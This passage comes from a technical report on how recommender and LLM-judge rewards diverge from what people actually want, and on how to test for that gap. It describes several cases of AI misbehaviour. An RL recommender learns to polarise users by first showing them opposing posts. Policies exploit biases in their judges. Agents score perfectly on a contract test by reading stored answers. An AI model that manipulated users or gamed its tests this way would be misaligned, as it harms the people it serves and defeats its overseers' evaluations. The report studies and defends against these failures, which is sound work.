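| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Readers' view of the other side | −0.17 |
| Readers' view of their own side | +0.08 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Readers felt happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious, with the engagement ranking. The researchers had predicted that it would increase happiness and reduce the other three emotions, because platforms test their rankings for retention.

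Twitter's internal experiments had shown that people spent more time on the service with the engagement ranking. Stated preferences also favored that ranking for tweets as a whole, though the survey difference was tiny, but they went against it for political tweets. The experiment therefore shows that engagement ranking gave people political tweets they didn't want, but not that it generally gives people what they don't want.

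Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same tweets, about 20 per reader. Each tweet scored 1 if the reader wanted to see more like it, 0 if the reader was indifferent and −1 if the reader did not. The researchers kept the top 10, breaking ties at random. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's, but it was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. It also contained less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards the other side. Ranking by stated preference could therefore protect people from abuse while giving them a more one-sided feed.

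This drawback may partly reflect the small pool of tweets. Readers might welcome civil posts from their opponents, but there may have been few of those among 20 tweets, half of which Twitter had picked for engagement. The study has other limits. Participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. They had to consider every tweet, whereas people normally scroll past many. The chronological feed isn't free of the algorithm's influence either, because people tend to follow accounts the algorithm has shown them, and authors learn to write what it promotes.

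Two other audits are relevant to these findings, although neither repeats the experiment. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) also compared Twitter's ranking with a chronological feed and, according to Milli and colleagues, found that the ranking selected more emotional tweets. For 51 far-left participants, the ranking made the far-left accounts they followed about 22% more visible, with an error range of 5% to 43%.

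The other audit, a study of X by Epstein and colleagues, used people's general values as the standard instead of their opinions of single posts. The average rank correlation with a person's own values was 0.30 for posts from accounts they followed and −0.15 for what the algorithm amplified. In the team's replication, the result for Democrats was similar (−0.20, compared with −0.23 in the main study), but for Republicans it changed from −0.04 to +0.04. The mismatch therefore seems well supported for Democrats but doubtful for Republicans. The proposed cause, that people reply to posts they disagree with, has less support, since the data on individual behaviour cover only 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people.

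### When recommendations change what people want

All four standards become harder to apply if the recommender changes the preferences it is supposed to serve. A person might start out enjoying cookery videos, with little interest in conspiracy theories. After a year of recommendations, they watch conspiracy videos every evening and say they are glad to have found them. Their choices, survey answers and loyalty all favour the new feed. Their considered judgement may favour it too, because they would now be judging it with changed preferences.

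This kind of change is called preference shift. It is often harmless or welcome, as when someone discovers jazz. But training may favour shifts that raise the reward, whether or not they are good for the person.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, point out that a recommender can predict clicks more accurately either by getting better at prediction or by making its audience easier to predict. It can do the latter by changing people's interests or by driving away those who are hard to predict. A system that learns only from the next click is normally not rewarded for changes that improve its accuracy later, so the incentive to change its audience still exists but is hidden from the learning process.

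Krueger and colleagues showed that changing the training method can reveal it. They simulated a news site where seeing a topic always increases a reader's interest in it, and readers become more or less loyal depending on how much the top story interests them. They trained 20 recommenders side by side and regularly replaced the least accurate with copies of the most accurate. Accuracy improved faster than with ordinary training, but the readers' interests also changed faster and further, and the audience narrowed sooner. Each recommender still learned only from immediate results, but the selection between them favoured those whose earlier recommendations had made readers more predictable.

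This matters for companies that train rankers on short-term signals and then keep the version with the best long-term metrics, as YouTube's two-level system does. Choosing between versions this way could favour those that change users, even though the training of each version ignores such changes. Krueger and colleagues did not test such a system, and they built the drift in users' interests into their simulation. They also tried moving recommenders between separate copies of the environment, so that none would benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in two simpler tests but not on the simulated news site.

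The incentive is explicit when a recommender learns over a long horizon. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) trained a recommender to make 30 recommendations in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Their "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. Drawing on studies of polarisation, they assumed that posts from the opposing side make a user more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a 75% chance.

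Showing this user only left-wing posts gets an average of 12 clicks. If eight right-wing posts are enough to push the user to the limit, those eight get 0.8 clicks and the remaining 22 left-wing posts get 16.5, for a total of 17.3. A recommender that optimizes only for the next click would never show the right-wing posts, but one that optimizes for total clicks might.

The trained policy spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying which side the user was on, the second quarter showing mostly posts from the opposing side, and the second half showing posts from the user's own side. It used this strategy on both left-wing and right-wing users but not on the centrist, and it behaved the same way with users who were not in the training set. The policy polarised users, yet it earned a reward similar to that of a simple alternative that recommended 10 posts at random and then stuck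 with the most successful source.

Kasirzadeh and Evans say that a policy exploits user tampering if it makes some recommendation that the same training would not have produced in a setting where recommendations couldn't affect users' preferences. The definition is precise, but engineers can apply it only in simulation, because they can't stop recommendations from influencing real users.

### A penalty for changing people

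Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose estimating preference shifts before launch and building them into the reward. They first train a model on past interactions to predict how a person's preferences would develop under a new recommender. They then score each chosen item three times: by the person's current preferences, by their initial preferences, and by the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations. The random feed stands in for having no recommender, and Carroll and colleagues call the changes that occur under it natural preference shifts. The new reward is a weighted sum of the three scores:

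R = value now + w₁ · value by initial preferences + w₂ · value by natural preferences

For the person in the example, suppose a conspiracy video is worth 0.9 by their current preferences, 0.2 by their initial ones and 0.3 by their natural ones. If the recommender had not changed their tastes, a cookery video would be worth 0.8 by their current preferences, 0.8 by their initial ones and 0.7 by their natural ones. The conspiracy feed scores higher if only current preferences count (0.9 to 0.8), but lower if all three are added with equal weights (1.4 to 2.3).

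Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, whose choices became more predictable if their preferences moved to certain points. The table gives the average total for each score over a sequence of recommendations.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
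| Short horizon, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |
| Long horizon, with penalty, trained on predicted users | 5.48 | 5.61 | 4.43 | 15.52 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender produced the most engagement and moved users furthest from where they began. The short-horizon one moved them less far in the same direction, so a short horizon reduced the problem without removing it. The penalised versions do well on the sum because they trained on it. The last row is more informative because it shows that the method still worked when the recommender trained on the predictive model instead of the simulated users, as it would have to in practice.

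The paper describes the loss of engagement as slight, but for the long-horizon recommender it was about 30%, which few companies would willingly accept. The method also requires engineers to make assumptions about how preferences lead to choices. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded, and that real preferences may change in more complicated ways.

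The baselines are debatable too. Scoring by initial preferences works against someone who has since taken up politics for their own reasons and wants to read about it. The random feed allows for some change, but it isn't neutral, because its content depends on what people upload. If half the videos on a service are about football, random recommendations will show everyone a lot of football.

Later theoretical work suggests that no choice of baseline will remove the difficulty. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight definitions of alignment for cases where preferences can change. Each definition either permits influence that people may not want or is too cautious.

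### Evidence from real users

The experiments on tampering all used simulated people whose preferences were programmed to change in response to recommendations. They show that training can find and exploit such an effect where it exists, but not how large the effect is on a real service.

Simulated users based on language models don't fill this gap. In *SimUSER* (2025), 50 of them browsed a service that recommended only action and horror films, and they came to rate those genres more highly, particularly after more than 20 pages. The paper presents this as a sign that the simulator reproduces a known human tendency, so the result is a test of the simulator and not new evidence about people.

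Experiments with real users have produced more modest results. Milli and colleagues found that tweets affected how people felt about their opponents immediately after reading them, but they also cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of the ranking algorithms on hostility between political camps over up to three months. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports another Facebook experiment, which reduced how much people saw from sources that shared their politics. Participants spent about as much time on Facebook as before and engaged at a higher rate with the like-minded posts they still saw. This suggests that their tastes did not simply follow what the feed supplied.

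These findings make it less plausible that a feed can quickly convert people to different political views. They are weaker evidence about gradual changes in taste, such as a growing appetite for short videos. Experiments that change the feed for only some users also can't measure what happens when a ranking algorithm changes what everybody posts.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment that found a lasting change with a different cause. A platform ran a temporary campaign for the public good as part of its content moderation. The campaign changed what people engaged with, and the recommender learned from their behaviour and reallocated their feeds between categories of content. People remained more engaged after the campaign ended. The evidence suggests that this was partly because the recommender had adapted, and not only because the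 campaign had persuaded people or caught their attention as something new.

This is good evidence that a recommender can make a brief change in behaviour last. It is not evidence of tampering in Kasirzadeh and Evans's sense, because the campaign caused the initial change and the recommender only responded to it. But behaviour recorded after such a campaign is a doubtful standard for judging the recommender, because the recommender helped to produce it.

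### Who should set the standard?

Epstein and colleagues ask whether a feed should follow the values of its designers, the average user or each individual user. The public's values also deserve consideration, since feeds affect people who never use them.

Designers can see the data, run experiments and turn a vague aim into something computable. Leaving the decision to them is also the only option that requires no new institutions. However, many work for companies that earn more when people stay longer, and the crisps example shows that even well-meaning designers can get it wrong if they misread what users do.

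Users know things about their own lives that no log contains, such as whether they meant to spend the evening reading. That is a strong reason to let them decide what is valuable to them. But few people adjust settings or answer surveys, so a system that relies on this input will mostly run on defaults that its designers chose. Users also have little reason to consider anyone else. A reader may enjoy posts that insult the other political side, but the people insulted have no say in that reader's ratings.

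That is the best argument for a public role, through regulation or perhaps panels of randomly chosen citizens who deliberate on the rules. But a tool for reducing anger could also reduce justified anger. Vendrov and Nixon give the examples of anger at genocide and at the failure to prepare for Hurricane Katrina, and warn that organisations could use such control to bury criticism of themselves. Public rules are therefore easier to defend for specific harms to others than for judgements about what makes an evening well spent.

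Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest combining several models, one for each group with a stake in the feed. The models for authors or for society could plan ahead, but the model representing the user would not, to reduce its incentive to change the user's preferences.

Milli and colleagues tested a simpler division. They again ranked tweets by what each reader wanted, but broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards the other side. If a reader says yes to 14 of 20 tweets and the feed has room for 10, this rule drops four of the 14, hostile ones first, so the reader still gets 10 tweets they wanted. Compared with both Twitter's ranking and the chronological feed, this version greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side. The rule works because a question with three possible answers produces many ties. If readers rated tweets from 1 to 100, there would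 be few ties and the rule would rarely apply.

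## Which tests reveal the gap before launch?

Suppose a team has chosen a standard for the intended objective, U, such as how people rate a recommendation the next day. Before launch, it can collect these ratings for perhaps a few thousand recommendations, which is too few to train a policy but enough to check the proxy reward, R. The errors this check can detect depend largely on which recommendations people rate. Ratings of past recommendations can show that a judge gets ordinary items wrong, but they provide little evidence about items that only the new policy would recommend. The team therefore also needs ratings of the new policy's own output to catch reward hacking.

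### Agreement with human ratings

Teams often validate a judge by correlating its scores with people's ratings. In this invented example, the correlation is 0.8, but the judge gives the wrong film a higher score for both viewers.

| | Ana, film 1 | Ana, film 2 | Ben, film 1 | Ben, film 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viewer's rating | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Judge's score | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 |

The correlation is high because the judge correctly predicts that Ana rates films more generously than Ben. This doesn't help a recommender choose between films for Ana, nor does it help in GRPO training, which compares only outputs for the same user.

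Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured the size of this problem for chatbot answers. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts, and Landesberg compared its choices with stored reference scores. The main measure was recovery, the share of the possible gain over random choice that the judge achieves:

recovery = (judge's picks − random picks) / (best picks − random picks)

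where each term is an average quality. Across all answers, the correlation between the judge and the reference was 0.47, which many teams would accept. Within prompts it was 0.27, and recovery was only 21.0%. The judge picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, when a random choice would manage 25%.

Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variation in the judge's scores and 81% of the variation in the reference scores, so the overall correlation mostly reflected agreement about which prompts had higher-scoring answers. Ties also made it harder to choose between answers to the same prompt. GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and it gave two answers the same score in two-thirds of comparisons. If four answers have a quality of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 and the judge ties them all, the choice is random and the expected quality is 0.74.

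The choice of test cases can also make a judge look better than it is. When Landesberg added deliberately unhelpful answers, the correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21% to 67%, though the judge was no better at separating good answers from slightly better ones. A recommender team that tests its judge on a person's favourite films mixed with random titles would get similarly inflated scores.

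Asking the judge to compare two answers directly cut ties from 60% to 4% of pairs and raised recovery on those pairs from 21% to 61%. But in a stricter test with four candidates and a limited budget, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer separately. Using a better judge helped more reliably. GPT-5.2, the best of five judges that Landesberg compared on a smaller sample, had a within-prompt correlation of 0.70 and a recovery of 69%. As a rough guide for this dataset, recovering half of the possible gain required a within-prompt correlation of about 0.42. The study tested fixed judges and trained no policy, so it didn't measure how well a judge holds up when a policy is optimised against it.

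For a recommender, the equivalent is the correlation between the judge's scores and the ratings within each user's candidates. Even this can mislead, because a judge that always scores bestsellers highest will often match people's ratings. Subtracting each item's average from both the judge's scores and the ratings shows how much of the agreement depends on the individual. Li and colleagues did the same subtraction with collaborative-filtering scores.

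Average error is an even worse guide than correlation. *LLM-AS-A-JUDGE IS NOT AN ORACLE* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system that rewrote a judge's instructions to bring its ratings of computer code closer to reference ratings. One rewrite deleted the scoring criteria, so the judge stopped giving scores, and the test software silently filled in a 3 out of 5 every time, which made the scores useless for ranking. The average error still fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system selected the broken version.

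Tuning a judge on the cases used to test it inflates its score too. In the same project, a judge matched 80% of the labels on the 15 code directories used for tuning but 51.9% on the full set of 54, which implies about 41% on the other 39. Overfitting may not explain the whole drop, because people labelled the first 15 and a model calibrated to those people labelled the rest. A recommender team can avoid both problems by setting aside human-rated users before tuning starts. The set must also be large enough that one case has little effect on the result. Several of Wahi's held-out sets had four to eight cases, so one case moved the result by 12 to 25 percentage points.

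### Judges that grade their own rankings

Even a well-validated judge is uninformative about a ranking it helped produce. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* with search systems from TREC, a long-running series of shared evaluations. They re-sorted each system's results using UMBRELA, a tool that prompts a language model to grade how relevant a passage is to a query. Human assessors found the new order better, so the grades contained useful information.

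When UMBRELA graded the re-sorted results, twelve systems scored above 0.95 on NDCG, but they scored only 0.68 to 0.72 when human assessors supplied the grades. In search, NDCG divides the credit a ranking earns by the credit the best possible ranking would earn under the same grades. A list sorted by UMBRELA's grades is therefore close to ideal under those grades, even if they are wrong. The human and automatic evaluations disagreed about which system was better in 18% of pairs, more than twice as often as before the re-sorting.

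A judge can also favour a ranking that it did not produce. Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, tested language model judges on search data from TREC 2019 and 2020 and found three weaknesses:

- They were more lenient than human assessors.
- They significantly favoured rankers that were themselves language models.
- They often missed differences between systems that were small but statistically significant.

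A lenient judge does no harm if it raises every system's score equally, but one that favours a particular kind of ranker can change which system wins. A team that replaces an older ranker with a language model would see an improvement partly because of this bias. A preliminary test found no bias for or against AI-written text, contrary to some earlier studies. Balog and colleagues also describe an entry that one research group built to exploit a publicly known judge. It came 5th in the automatic evaluation and 28th in the human one.

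In *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026) turned eight ranking models into judges. Each rated itself highest, then models from its own family, then the others. On data from 2022, one judge, Rank1-14B, still put 60 search systems in nearly the same order as human assessors did (a rank correlation of 0.937). It agreed with them much less on individual passages, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.421, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Errors on single passages partly cancel across a whole system, and 60 very different systems are easy to put in order. A recommender team usually compares two or three similar versions, where neither advantage applies.

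These experiments concern search, but a recommender trained on SASRec's scores and then evaluated with them has the same circularity. Dietz and colleagues suggest using several judges and excluding the vote of any judge related to the system under test. They also recommend keeping human assessors involved, because different models learn from overlapping data.

### Estimating a new policy from old logs

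Logs record how people responded to the old policy's choices, and a new policy would choose differently. Inverse-probability estimation corrects for this by giving more weight to the choices that the new policy would make more often:

estimate = (1/n) · Σ [π_new(a_i | x_i) / π_old(a_i | x_i)] · R_i

Here n is the number of logged recommendations, x_i is the user's situation, a_i is the item shown and R_i is the logged reward. The two probabilities are the chances that each policy shows that item in that situation.

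Suppose a service shows one of two films on each of 1,000 visits, and R is 1 if the visitor plays the film and 0 otherwise. The numbers are invented.

| | Film A | Film B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance under the old policy | 90% | 10% |
| Chance under the new policy | 50% | 50% |
| Weight | 0.56 | 5 |
| Times shown | 900 | 100 |
| Plays | 90 | 20 |
| Plays the viewer was glad of | 80 | 4 |

The old policy earned 0.11 plays per visit, and the estimate for the new one is (90 × 0.56 + 20 × 5)/1,000 = 0.15. This is correct because people play A 10% of the times it is shown and B 20%. In general, the old policy shows an item with probability π_old, and multiplying by π_new/π_old gives π_new. On average, each item therefore counts as often as the new policy would show it.

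The method estimates R accurately, but that doesn't help if R is the wrong reward. Film B has misleading artwork, and most people who play it regret it. If we count only the plays people were glad about, the old policy averaged 0.084 per visit and the new one would average 0.064. A team that looked only at plays would launch a policy that makes its users worse off. The same formula can reveal this drop if the logs include people's ratings, so collecting ratings for a random sample of recommendations is worthwhile even when R doesn't use them.

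Rarely shown items cause a different failure. Suppose the old policy shows film C once in 1,000 visits and the new one would show it half the time, so C's weight is 500. If people play C 10% of the times it is shown, it should add 0.05 to the estimate. But a log of 1,000 visits has about a 90% chance of containing no plays of C, and then C adds nothing. If the log contains one play, C adds 0.5, ten times too much. If the old policy never shows C, reweighting can't correct the estimate.

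A low effective sample size is a warning sign. It is calculated as (Σw)²/Σw², where w is each recommendation's weight. For films A and B it is 360, so the 1,000 logged visits provide about as much information as 360 visits under the new policy. If C appeared once in the log, the effective sample size would be only about 4. The problem is worse for lists of ten items, because the old policy may never have shown the exact list the new one would choose.

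Teams often cap large weights, which makes the estimate more stable but biases it towards the old policy's results. They can also use a model to predict the missing rewards, but the model's errors then enter the estimate. Neither fix helps much with reward hacking, because a policy that exploits a judge tends to recommend items that the old policy rarely showed.

### Distances between reward functions

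Another approach is to compare R and U directly, without choosing a new policy first. EPIC, which Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2021, and STARC, a family of measures that Skalse and colleagues introduced in 2024, both calculate a distance between two reward functions. They first remove differences that can't affect which policy is better. In tasks with many steps, these include bonuses that cancel out over time. For a recommender that treats each choice separately, the calculation is simpler:

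1. For each user, subtract the average reward across items, because adding the same amount to every item changes no decision.
2. For EPIC, calculate the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 to 1.
3. For a typical STARC measure, treat each adjusted reward as a vector, scale it to length 1, and measure the distance between the two vectors.

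For one user, the three videos from the start have a U of 0, 1 and 10 and an R of 0, 9 and 10. Both rewards rank the videos identically, so a test of ranking accuracy doesn't reveal the gap. But the correlation between U and R is 0.65, which gives an EPIC distance of 0.42 and a STARC distance of 0.84. These distances detect a misspecification that affects policies but not the order of single videos.

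EPIC's guarantee limits how much true reward a team loses by optimising the proxy, provided that the comparison data cover the situations the policies will meet. With STARC measures, a small distance between the proxy and the true reward rules out a large loss from switching to a policy that scores higher on the proxy, while a large distance means that some such switch causes a large loss.

The upper limit is easy to derive for one user. Let u and v be the scaled versions of U and R, and let δ be the difference in the probabilities that two policies assign to each video, π₁ − π₂. If R rates π₂ at least as highly as π₁, then v·δ ≤ 0, so

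u·δ ≤ (u − v)·δ ≤ √2 × distance

because δ is never longer than √2. Before scaling, the adjusted U in the example has a length of 7.8, so switching from π₁ to π₂ can cost at most 7.8 × √2 × 0.84, or about 9.2. The worst actual case costs 8. A policy that shows the best video 90% of the time and the worst 10% of the time averages 9 on both measures. Always showing the middle video also averages 9 on R, but only 1 on U.

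The calculation is hard to use because it needs U as a reference. A team can compare this month's reward with last month's, but if both omit regret, the distance between them may be tiny even though both are far from U. If ratings cover only some items, the distance applies only to those items.

Both measures also treat R and 2R as identical. That is right for ranking policies but not for training with a KL penalty, where doubling the reward has the same effect as halving β. In Gans's example, halving β turned a gain in acceptability into a loss. GRPO avoids this problem because it divides rewards by their standard deviation.

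### Removing a bias or moving it

Suppose a recommender writes a short reason for each film, and a check finds that the judge overrates long reasons. An obvious repair is to subtract the effect of length:

R′ = R − g · length

where g is the weight on length in the best linear fit to R on an audit set, a fixed collection of outputs used for testing. Afterwards, the same fit gives length a weight of zero, so the repair appears to have worked.

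Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, show that training may then exploit a different bias. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model with GRPO and subtracted a length penalty from its reward. With the strongest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a team that relied on that test would have missed the damage. Without the penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty caused the change. A likely reason is that removing cautious qualifications makes an answer both shorter and more confident.

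The paper, published in May, also proves that no score on a fixed audit set can reliably tell a successful repair from a harmful one. A simple case shows why. Suppose that

R = length + confidence + quality

and U is quality alone. Subtracting length leaves R′ = confidence + quality. Each feature has a standard deviation of 1 and, among the starting policy's outputs, follows a normal distribution. The exp(R/β) rule then raises a feature's average by its covariance with the reward, divided by β. With β at 1, removing length from the reward changes average confidence by minus its correlation with length, and does the same for quality.

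The table gives four possible starting policies, with invented correlations.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | Successful repair |
| −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.3 | Improvement, with a new bias |
| −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Harmful bias substitution |
| 0 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |

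R, R′, U and the audit set are the same in all four rows, so every score that depends only on them is also the same, including accuracy, correlation with length, and the EPIC and STARC distances. Knowing the true quality of every output in the audit set would not help the team tell the rows apart. STARC's guarantee still holds, but its bound applies to all policies, so it has to be loose enough to allow both the gains and the losses in the table.

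The proof assumes a single choice with no later steps, a policy that training has fully optimised under a KL penalty, and features that are distinct from one another. It also varies the starting policy while the audit set stays fixed, so it doesn't rule out audits that use outputs from the team's own starting policy. With such an audit set, the team could measure the correlations in the table and predict the outcome. In principle, it could predict the outcome for any reward by reweighting those outputs with exp(R/β). But this is again inverse-probability estimation, which fails when training favours outputs that are rare in the sample.

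A second theorem shows that a team can identify the correct row of the table by training one policy on R and another on R′, then comparing their outputs on true quality and on every other feature that might attract a bias. The proof is short because these measurements are the quantities that define the outcomes. Someone still has to measure true quality on the new outputs, and the result covers only the features on the team's list. If flattery isn't on the list, the policy could shift towards it during training without anyone noticing.

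Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published methods for reducing reward bias and found that none reported all the evidence needed to confirm success. They also retested a published correction for length on five reward models. Across all prompts, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. As in Landesberg's study, the overall correlation did not show what happened within each prompt. Within prompts, four of the corrected models favoured short answers on one benchmark, three of them more strongly than they had favoured or penalised length before.

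One recommendation is to test a repair with at least two starting policies. Full training isn't always necessary, because a team can generate several outputs, keep the one with the highest reward, and examine what this selects. For a recommender, the team might track price, popularity, genre, the tone of any written explanation, and how often each item is shown.

### Stress tests for the judge

A team can also test a judge by changing its input and checking that the score drops when it should and otherwise stays the same. *RubricRobustness* tests automatic graders with answers damaged by reversing statements, deleting parts or adding irrelevant text. *MAWILE* (2026) also changes the judge's instructions and criteria. In its experiments, more accurate judges were often better at detecting real damage, but not necessarily better at ignoring irrelevant changes.

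A personalised judge also needs a test that swaps the user's history for someone else's. If the scores barely change, the judge is rating items in general rather than their fit to the user. Audits of loophole exposure add a measure of how often the policy produces each flawed pattern.

Perturbation tests measure how sensitive a judge is to changes in its input, not whether its judgements are correct. A judge could pass every test while applying the wrong standard, for example by consistently rewarding explanations that lead people to watch films they later regret.

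Other tests look for signs of hacking in the policy's behaviour. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, combined six detectors for anomalies such as a weakening correlation between the proxy and true rewards. On 2,156 expert-labelled episodes of games, robot control and similar tasks, the detectors caught 81.7% of the hacked episodes, and 78.4% of their alarms were correct. Shihab and colleagues also report a 34% gap between R (clicks) and U (satisfaction) in a simulated recommender.

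These rates would probably be worse in practice. About 21% of the labelled episodes involved hacking, which implies that the detectors raised a false alarm on about 6% of the rest. If only 2% of a team's runs involved hacking, about one alarm in five would be correct. Some of the detectors also need the true reward, which a recommender team can measure only for a small sample.

An easier check is a canary, a test case that a system can pass only if it has seen the answer. Wahi describes agents that scored 47 out of 47 on a contract test by reading stored answers. One of the expected answers was accidentally wrong, which made the perfect score suspicious. Without access to the answer files, the agents scored 68.1%. A recommender team could replace a few hidden items in its test data with random ones. A model that predicts the random items far more often than chance has probably seen the test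 answers.

### A procedure for a recommender team

The steps below run from cheap to expensive, so an early failure saves the cost of later tests.

1. **Collect ratings.** Write the question that stands for U, such as "Are you glad you watched this?". Ask it about several similar candidates per user, include some randomly chosen items, and set aside a group of users whose ratings nobody uses for tuning.
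2. **Check choices within users.** Report the within-user correlation, ties and recovery, and compare the judge with a simple ranking by average item score. If the judge doesn't beat that ranking, it adds nothing personal to the reward.
3. **Stress-test the judge.** Damage explanations, swap user histories and add canaries. Fix the failures, then repeat step 2 on users the team hasn't examined yet.
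4. **Choose a separate evaluator.** Keep the reward model and its relatives out of the final evaluation, and have people check a sample of the evaluator's verdicts.
5. **Use the logs to reject bad candidates.** Estimate the new policy's effect on R and on any logged ratings. Ignore the estimate if the effective sample size is small or the policy favours items that the logs barely cover.
6. **Increase the optimisation gradually.** For each user, select the highest-reward item from 2, 8 and then 32 candidates, and have people rate the selections. If R keeps rising while the ratings fall, training on R is likely to make things worse.
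7. **Run short training from two starting models.** Compare ratings and tracked features before and after, separately for new users and for each main category. With 400 ratings per policy and a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.07, so a gap of 0.05 could easily be chance.
8. **Retest after every repair.** When the team corrects a bias in R, it should repeat steps 6 and 7, because a better score on the old audit set can't show where the training pressure has gone.

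A policy that passes can go to a small live trial whose size and stopping conditions are agreed in advance.

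## What can experiments on live users add?

A live experiment measures how people respond to a new recommender, which tests before launch can only estimate. In a randomised comparison, or A/B test, the service randomly assigns each user to the old recommender or the new one and compares the results. Random assignment makes large groups nearly alike in age, taste, free time and everything else, including things nobody recorded. If one large group then watches 2% more than the other, the difference in recommender is almost certainly the cause.

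An A/B test can therefore settle whether a changed reward, R, raised or lowered a measured outcome. It needs a lot of people if the outcome is hard to move. In *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, Chou (2026) gives the standard formula for the number of users in each group:

n = (z + 0.84)² · 2ω / τ²

Here τ is the effect the team wants to detect, ω is the variance of the outcome between users, z sets how strong the evidence must be, and 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Suppose 90% of subscribers renew, so ω is 0.09, and z is 1.645. Detecting a change of one percentage point takes about 11,000 users per group, but detecting a change of a tenth of a point takes about 1.1 million.

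Large platforms run at least 10,000 experiments a year, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. A typical experiment lasts three days to three months, which is too short to observe the yearly outcomes that companies care about most.

### What a short test misses

A test detects only the harms that the service measures. If a team tested the two film policies from the log estimation example on live users, it would correctly find that plays rise. It would discover users' regret only by asking them, no matter how many took part.

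**Slow effects.** Most workshop participants thought that a change rarely helps in the short run and harms in the long run, or the reverse. In 200 Netflix tests, the launch decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. But one of the exceptions they identified was changes to content-quality signals, which a team often makes when it repairs a reward. Sigerson and colleagues cite these cases:

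| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed quality terms, such as a clickbait penalty, from some users' ranking | More activity after one month | Less activity after two years |
| YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time up after three months |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Less time spent at first | More time spent after a year |

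A team that judged these changes by their early effect on activity would have made the wrong decision each time. Such reversals may be more common than the records show, because platforms tend to stop experiments that start badly.

Even when an effect doesn't reverse, a short test can greatly understate it. On social media, a ranking change can take about a month to reach half of its eventual effect on the number of daily users. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, only about 15% of it appears in a one-week test.

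The remedy is a long-run holdout, a small random group that keeps the old version for months or years. At least seven platforms run some tests of a single feature for three months or more. Engineers have to do extra work to maintain both versions, and if the new version keeps changing, the comparison measures the combined effect of all the changes. The workshop still concluded that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment.

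**Effects on authors.** Authors have little reason to write for a new ranking formula when only 1% of readers get it, but a full launch gives them one. In the four-post example, a rise in the share of provocations cut the feed's average value from 0.45 to 0.10. A small test would measure 0.45, but the service could end up with 0.10 after launch. Keeping some readers on the old formula as a holdout doesn't solve this, because they read posts by the same authors.

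An experiment can miss effects that spread between users. Suppose a new reward leads each person in the test group to write two more angry replies a week, and half of all users are in that group. If the replies go to people at random, users in both groups receive one more a week on average. The test finds no difference in angry replies received, but after launch users receive two more on average. Assigning whole communities or countries instead of individuals reduces the problem, but leaves fewer independent units to compare. The groups can also affect each other through the recommender if it learns from both groups' data.

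Short tests overrepresent people who visit often and omit anyone who doesn't visit during the test. People who have already left because of a bad recommender therefore don't affect the result.

### When a good predictor of retention misleads

One way to choose an early metric that predicts retention is to find something that people who stay do more often than people who leave. This can fail if a third factor, such as free time, influences both that behaviour and retention.

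Take 1,000 invented users of a video service, and call anyone who watches at least ten videos in the first week a heavy viewer.

| | Plenty of free time | Little free time |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 500 | 500 |
| Heavy viewers | 400 | 100 |
| Heavy viewers who stay | 90% | 60% |
| Other users who stay | 90% | 60% |

Overall, 84% of heavy viewers stay (420 of 500), compared with 66% of the others (330 of 500). Among people with the same amount of free time, however, heavy viewing makes no difference to retention.

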